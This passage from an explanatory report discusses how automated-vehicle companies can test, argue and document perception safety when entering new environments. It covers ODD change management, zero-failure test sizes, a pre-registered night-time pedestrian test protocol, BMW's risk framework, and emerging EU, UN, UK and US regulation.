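To compare environments, the company needs to know which parts of its safety case depend on which features of the environment. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* describes a tool in which engineers link each safety requirement to the elements of the environment it depends on. When the ODD changes, an algorithm lists the requirements that need attention. To compare very different places, such as a warehouse and a public road, the method uses shared abstract concepts like "Humans at Risk". This concept includes both warehouse workers and pedestrians, so engineers can check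 whether the argument for one covers the other. Fraunhofer IESE sells consulting on the method and gives no figures for how much work it saves. The algorithm only follows links that engineers have entered, so it won't find an unlisted factor such as street lighting.

Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, propose a similar idea for networks that developers retrain. They call it transfer assurance: parts of the safety case stay fixed while engineers reassess the others. When developers first build the system, they also create monitors for the assumptions in its safety case. One example is a network that classifies an object correctly 87% of the time and should meet it once in ten hours of operation. That means one error in about 77 hours. If the object turns up every hour in the new environment, there will be an error every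 7.7 hours although the network is exactly as good as before, and the monitor should raise an alarm. (It counts the network's own reports, however, so objects that the network never detects don't reach the count.)

People then judge what the change affects. They may retrain the network and repeat only part of the original assurance process, which *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) describes in full. They may also leave the network unchanged and restrict where it operates. Picardi and colleagues admit that there is no guidance yet on choosing between such options, and that they have no strategy for partially assuring a retrained network. The lack of a strategy is a large gap because partial assurance is the point of the proposal.

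Conditions that occur in both places still need a spot check. In the invented city of Weston, the system failed in 6% of night encounters, compared with 2% at home, because fewer streets were lit. In 300 night runs there, a team would expect 6 failures if the home rate held and 18 at the true rate. If the team treats 11 or more failures as a warning, it has about a 97% chance of noticing the change and a 4% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a smaller change would take more runs.

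A "no worse than" belief is also easier to defend for one condition than for a whole city. For example, an outsider can use a map of street lamps and a few hundred runs to check the claim that "night driving here is no harder, because more of the streets are lit."

New conditions need their own experiments. If the new city has snow and the permitted failure probability is 1%, the company needs 299 runs in snow without a failure to be 95% confident that the system meets that limit. Those runs should vary the snowfall, the light and the pedestrians' clothing, because the effect of snow may depend on all three. Until the runs are complete, the company can open the service but keep the cars off the road when it snows.

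The amount of driving can grow in stages as well. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes limiting the scale of operation to keep the risk acceptable, and extending it on the evidence of safe operation so far. The zero-failure formula gives a rough idea of how fast operation can grow. After n encounters without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so the next m encounters could bring up to 3m/n failures on average. A company that doubles its total number of encounters at each stage therefore accepts up to three failures per stage on average. To keep that figure to 0.3, it can add only a tenth of its total so far at each stage.

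Companies have no fixed threshold for deciding when to move to a new environment. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, found that they decide using a mix of requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement. The possible outcomes include release, release within a restricted ODD, more testing and redesign. The study recommends turning failures on the road into new test scenarios. A company may also respond to such failures by narrowing the ODD again, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving after its cars entered closed lanes.

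## What makes an experimental programme reviewable?

When a company relies on its own tests as it enters a new city, it is also asking regulators and residents to rely on them. Outsiders can rarely repeat thousands of track runs, so a reviewer mostly has to work from what the company recorded and when it recorded it.

Detailed records let readers find mistakes. Sarkar's paper gives the rules behind its design, so readers can correct its Resolution IV label. Jang's paper gives the formula and the fitted version effect, so readers can see why its crash forecasts are too low. Readers would not have been able to find either problem if the papers had reported only that "the system passed 99.5% of our tests".

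### A protocol for pedestrians at night

The invented protocol below uses the earlier requirement that the system detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, classify each one as a pedestrian, and report their position to within 1 metre. The company signs and dates the protocol before the first run.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At night, the system fails the requirement in fewer than 1% of encounters in each of four conditions: dry or rainy, on lit or unlit streets |
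| Limits of the claim | Streets in the home city, speeds up to 50 km/h, rain up to 10 mm per hour |
| System | Software version 4.2 and its digital fingerprint; sensor models and their positions on the car |
| Factors set on purpose | Rain (none, or 2 to 10 mm per hour) and street lighting (on or off) |
| Factors drawn at random | Coat, height, walking direction and distance from the nearest parked car, in the proportions that observers counted at 40 street sites |
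| Factors left out | Snow and fog (the car doesn't operate in them), dirt on the lens (a separate test covers it), groups of pedestrians (not enough track time) |
| Pass rule | 628 runs in each condition, with at most 2 failures in each and no extra runs |
| Custody of the test | An outside laboratory draws up the list of runs after it receives the software, and keeps the list secret until the test |
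| Records | Sensor data, true positions and system output for every run, including aborted runs and the reason for each |
| Analysis | A script that the company wrote and tried out on simulated results before the first run |
| The claim lapses if | The software or a sensor changes, the car leaves the limits above, or road monitoring finds a failure rate above 1% in any condition |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes, so a reviewer can confirm which software the laboratory tested, without reading the software itself.

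A system that fails in 1% of encounters in some condition has a 5% chance of passing in that condition. It must pass in all four, so its overall chance of passing is at most 5%. As in Wiesbrock's rule, allowing a few failures lets more good systems pass. A system that fails in 0.1% of encounters in each condition would pass in all four 90% of the time, compared with 30% for the shorter test of 299 runs without a failure.

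The company has to set the limit on the failure rate in advance because it could otherwise fit the limit to the results. For example, five failures in 628 runs support a limit of 1.7% but not 1%, and the company could claim afterwards that 2% had always been its target.

Aborted runs need the same care. Suppose a car fails in 12 runs, and in ten of them the crew brakes because the car hasn't reacted and logs the run as aborted. If the company leaves out the aborted runs, it will report two failures instead of 12.

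When a company gives its reasons for leaving factors out of its experiments, a reviewer can dispute them. For example, if the company left out groups of pedestrians because it was short of track time, that doesn't show that groups are easy to detect, so the company should narrow its claim to pedestrians who walk alone.

A computer can check some of these entries. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, wrote an ODD in a configuration language from Apple. In their example, the program rejects any lane width outside 2.7 to 3.2 metres, but it can't check whether anyone has tested the car in a 3-metre lane. They also recommend version control that records the reason and approval for every change, which would show a reviewer whether someone widened the ODD after the tests.

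### Tuning to a known test

The laboratory keeps the list of runs secret because developers can tune a system to a test they know. Volkswagen did this deliberately with diesel cars whose software detected a laboratory emissions test and switched on the full emission controls only during the test.

It can also happen when nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a company gives the 299-run test to 20 software versions, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1%. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Real versions share most of their code, which lowers this figure. But developers also study the failures and fix those particular cases, which can raise the score without making the system much better on the road.

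One remedy is to register the number of attempts beforehand and require more clean runs in each. If each of the 20 versions must complete 597 clean runs instead of 299, the chance that any of them passes by luck is at most 5%. This works only if every attempt uses runs that the developers haven't seen, so the laboratory should draw a new list each time. It can publish the ranges and frequencies it draws from, and release old lists for training.

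A secret set of recordings similarly becomes less useful as a test the more it is used, because developers learn a little about its contents from each score, even if they never see an image.

### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

A safety case is, in the words of Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a "structured, evidence-based argument" that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. With invented results, and with the claim narrowed as above, the protocol could enter a safety case like this:

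| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At night, version 4.2 fails to report a lone pedestrian correctly in fewer than 1% of encounters in each of the four conditions |
| Argument | A system at or above the limit in any condition would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, and the runs had the same mix of pedestrians as the city's streets |
| Evidence | 0, 2, 1 and 2 failures in the four conditions, with the recordings, the script and the laboratory's list of runs |
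| Doubt | Artificial rain may affect the sensors differently from natural rain, the 40 sites may not represent the city, and an unlisted factor may matter |

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so making them write down their doubts helps. Each doubt should lead to a check that could make the company withdraw the claim. For example, if they doubt that artificial rain is realistic enough, the company could record pedestrians on real wet nights and state beforehand how much shorter the detection distance may be than in artificial rain.

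This claim about perception supports a larger one, that the car seldom injures pedestrians at night. Werling and colleagues connect the two with a simple product:

injury rate = rate of the situation × probability of failure × probability of a collision × probability of injury

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the car's path once in 100 hours, half of all perception failures lead to a collision, and a fifth of those collisions cause a severe injury. If the company allows one severe injury in 100 million hours from this situation, perception can fail in at most 0.001% of encounters. The protocol's limit of 1% is therefore a thousand times too high for a car with a single detector. Even with three independent sensors, two of which must agree, each sensor could miss at most about 0.18% of pedestrians.

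The company should do this calculation before it writes the protocol. Otherwise it may run a flawless experiment that supports a uselessly weak claim.

### How BMW went from injuries to sensors

BMW's framework begins with that calculation. The framework supported the approval of the company's traffic-jam system, which counts as Level 3 because it may ask the driver to take over. BMW requires injuries to be less frequent than with human drivers, by a safety factor, and applies this criterion separately to injuries of any severity, severe or fatal injuries, and deaths.

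Engineers look for hazard scenarios, which are traffic situations where the car's behaviour could cause harm. They can accept the risk, change the product or set a safety requirement. Werling and colleagues give an invented example of each option.

In the example, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead about six times in a billion hours. Even if the car never reacted and a tenth of the crashes caused severe injury, there would be 0.6 such crashes per billion hours. Human drivers in the example cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, so the engineers accept the risk. They drop automatic lane changes because the sensors seem unlikely to meet the required failure rate.

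In the third example, the vehicle ahead steers around a stopped vehicle that is partly in the lane. This happens once in 50 hours. If the car under test never reacted and a tenth of the crashes were fatal, it would cause two fatal crashes per 1,000 hours. The engineers allow one per billion hours, so the car may fail in at most 5 of 10 million such encounters. Testing the whole car as a black box would take about two million successful runs, so the design relies on three sensors.

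Engineers next use factor screening, the designed experiments described earlier, to find what affects each sensor. They then fit empirical models of how often each speed, position and vehicle type occurs (from fleet data), how detection distance depends on these factors (from track tests), and how injury risk depends on the change of speed in a crash (from accident records).

The models have to preserve relations between factors. If they treated rain's effects on detection and on braking separately, they would underestimate the risk.

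A stochastic simulation combines the models. Each run randomly draws a blocking vehicle, its position and the speed of BMW's car, then a detection distance for each sensor and a braking error. It then calculates whether the cars collide, at what speed, and how likely an injury is. Many runs give an injury rate for the scenario, and BMW can release the system if the total over all scenarios meets the criterion.

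Sensitivity analysis shows which uncertainties contribute most to the result. Engineers improve a sensor if it is too variable and run more tests if they have too little data. After release, BMW monitors whether the cars and the traffic behave as the models predict, and can switch the system off on particular stretches of road.

The framework's great strength is that a reviewer can trace a limit on injuries to a detection distance in metres. However, the calculated risk excludes software bugs. Developers control those by following the methods in ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, because there is no widely accepted statistical test of software reliability.

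### What outsiders can't check

Werling and colleagues warn that their examples sacrifice realism, especially in the numbers, so outsiders can't use them to check the real car's miss rates, how often its sensors fail together, or its total risk. The approval shows that an authority accepted BMW's evidence, but the public can't judge whether that decision was right.

Readers can find a slip in the paper only because it gives the counts and the formula. In one example, the three sensors miss the blocking vehicle 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 track runs. The paper prints failure probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000, but its own formula gives 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. If the sensors are independent, the printed values give the whole system a failure probability of 1.1 in 10 million, within the limit of 5 in 10 million. The correct values give 110 in 10 million, 22 times the limit. Neither figure describes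 BMW's car.

In the comparison with human drivers, BMW leaves out collisions that other road users cause and its system can't prevent. A reviewer would also have to confirm that the figure for human drivers leaves out such collisions, since otherwise the comparison favours the car.

A company can keep some of this secret and still allow review. Companies have good reasons for secrecy, because test data are expensive and competitors could learn from them. A company could publish its protocol and the number of runs and failures in each condition, show the recordings and the analysis script to an assessor under a confidentiality agreement, and keep the network's parameters to itself. Withholding the parameters would hardly hinder the assessor, since people can't interpret most of them.

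An opinion piece in Streetsblog similarly argues that regulators need evidence that the vehicle recognises unusual situations, responds safely and lets authorised people intervene, but don't need every line of software.

Sealed software limits a reviewer in two ways. The reviewer can't group failures as Spotlight does, because that requires the network's internal features, and can't check whether a test image was in the training data. New recordings by an independent laboratory solve the second problem.

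### Would another study give the same result?

Rerunning the script on the company's recordings checks only the calculation. An assessor needs new runs to find out whether the result depends on the particular streets, coats and nights in the original study.

Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, define external validity as the probability that the results of two independent studies of the same size differ by no more than a stated tolerance. Both studies keep some factors fixed, such as the time of day, and draw the levels of others at random, such as the street. They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose kernel defines how similar two results are.

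Suppose a company compares software versions A and B at randomly chosen street sites and records which detects a pedestrian from further away. Let the kernel be 1 if the same version wins at two sites and 0 if not. If A wins at a share q of the sites in one study and q′ in the other, the formula reduces to

MMD = √2 |q − q′|

If A is better at 80% of all sites in the city, and the two shares may differ by at most 10 percentage points, the chance of agreement is:

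| Sites in each study | 10 | 50 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the two results agree | 61% | 83% | 96% |

Matteucci and Neumann also prove an upper bound on the number of sites needed for agreement with probability α:

n ≤ 2(1 − k̄) / ((1 − α)ε²)

Here k̄ is the average similarity of two random results, which is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and ε is the tolerance on the MMD, √2 × 0.1 = 0.14. For α = 95%, the bound is 640 sites, about five times as many as the example needs. They therefore also show how to estimate the number of sites needed from a small preliminary study.

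The number of sites needed depends heavily on the question. If the company only wants to know whether A wins at most sites, ten are nearly enough, because two ten-site studies would both reach that conclusion 94% of the time. Other kernels in the paper test whether one option keeps its rank, the top few stay the same, or the whole order holds. A kernel that treats all results as alike would make any study look perfectly repeatable, so the company should fix the kernel and tolerance in advance, as with the pass rule.

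The method covers only the range of conditions that the studies sample. If all 120 sites are in the home city, a high score doesn't show that A would also win in Weston. The method also assumes that experimenters can choose the levels of the random factors independently, which isn't true of factors such as temperature and snow.

### What standards and European law ask for

| Document | What developers have to do | What remains open |
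|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Find and reduce hazards that arise when nothing is broken but perception or decisions fall short, and keep monitoring after release | How to turn a limit on injuries into a limit for each component |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Extend safety work to machine learning, with more attention to data and tools | The same, because it assumes that the AI component already has its limits |
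| UL 4600 | Write a safety case that addresses a long list of topics | How much risk is acceptable and how much testing is enough |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Give the authority the ODD, scenarios, methods, results and their uncertainty | The ODD and the acceptance criteria, both of which the manufacturer sets |

Werling and colleagues criticise the two ISO documents for a gap that their own framework fills, but the gap is real. A team could follow both documents and still set a 1% limit on missed pedestrians without ever comparing it with an acceptable rate of injuries.

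The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves in a defined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. It leaves lane-keeping systems to a separate UN regulation, No. 157. (The details here are from the original text. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.)

Under the regulation, risk is unreasonable if its overall level is higher than for manually driven vehicles in comparable services. This limits an average, like the overall failure rate R, so a system could meet it and still fail often on wet nights. A separate rule reduces this danger by requiring the car to handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios in its ODD.

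The regulation also requires that when a car has a collision or starts an emergency manoeuvre, the record identifies the software version it was running. A reviewer who knew the distance driven on each version could then compare versions, which isn't possible with the mileage figures Waymo publishes.

### New rules at the UN and in national governments

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on automated driving, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). At the same session, it adopted a parallel regulation for vehicle approval, which the vehicle rules database GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as No. 185. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation and on tracks and roads, write a safety case, and report on their vehicles after release.

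According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict tests and pass marks. This approach suits systems with very different ODDs, but a weak safety case may get through if the assessor lacks the time or skill to challenge it. A draft guidance document, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, explains how to assess simulations and safety cases but adds no obligations. The motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*.

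NHTSA said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first US federal performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Streetsblog. If the standards set fixed tests with pass marks, outsiders could compare companies more easily by their test results than by their safety cases, but companies could also tune their systems to the tests.

*UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that, under the draft principles, comparisons with human drivers must use data from comparable locations and circumstances that are also sufficiently representative of Great Britain. A company with a good safety record in Phoenix would therefore have to show why that record is relevant to driving in Leeds.

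### An experiment on public roads

Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that European approval of automated cars turns public roads into an extension of the laboratory. Authorities can't fully inspect how a car will behave in traffic, so Regulation 2022/1426 limits the ODD, requires scenario tests of the whole vehicle, and relies on road tests and monitoring after release. In Eriksson's view, the approval process never resolves the remaining risks, and the public become subjects of a continuing experiment.

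A system that passes the invented protocol could still have a failure rate of almost 1%. If the fleet meets 1,000 pedestrians a week in the tested conditions, it could miss up to ten of them. Most misses wouldn't lead to a collision, but the pedestrians haven't agreed to take part.

The case for monitoring is still strong. No test before release can include a kind of scooter that doesn't exist yet, and Waymo discovered some of its problems with closed freeway lanes only once its cars were in service. A regulator who demanded certainty before release could never approve a car, and if the cars are safer than human drivers, delaying their release also leads to deaths. Without monitoring, the same risks would remain unmeasured.

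Monitoring can also overlook cases where the car fails to detect a pedestrian but doesn't hit them, because these cases trigger none of the events that cars must record under the 2022 text, such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and system failures. A company could estimate how often this happens by having people check a random sample of recordings.

Even with a perfect count, noticing a problem takes time. Suppose the failure rate on rainy, unlit streets rises from 1% to 3%, and the fleet meets 100 pedestrians there each week. If the company suspends service in those conditions after nine or more misses in four weeks, it has an 85% chance of catching the change within that time, and a 2% chance of a false alarm if the rate stays at 1%. On average, the cars would miss 12 pedestrians in four weeks at the higher rate.
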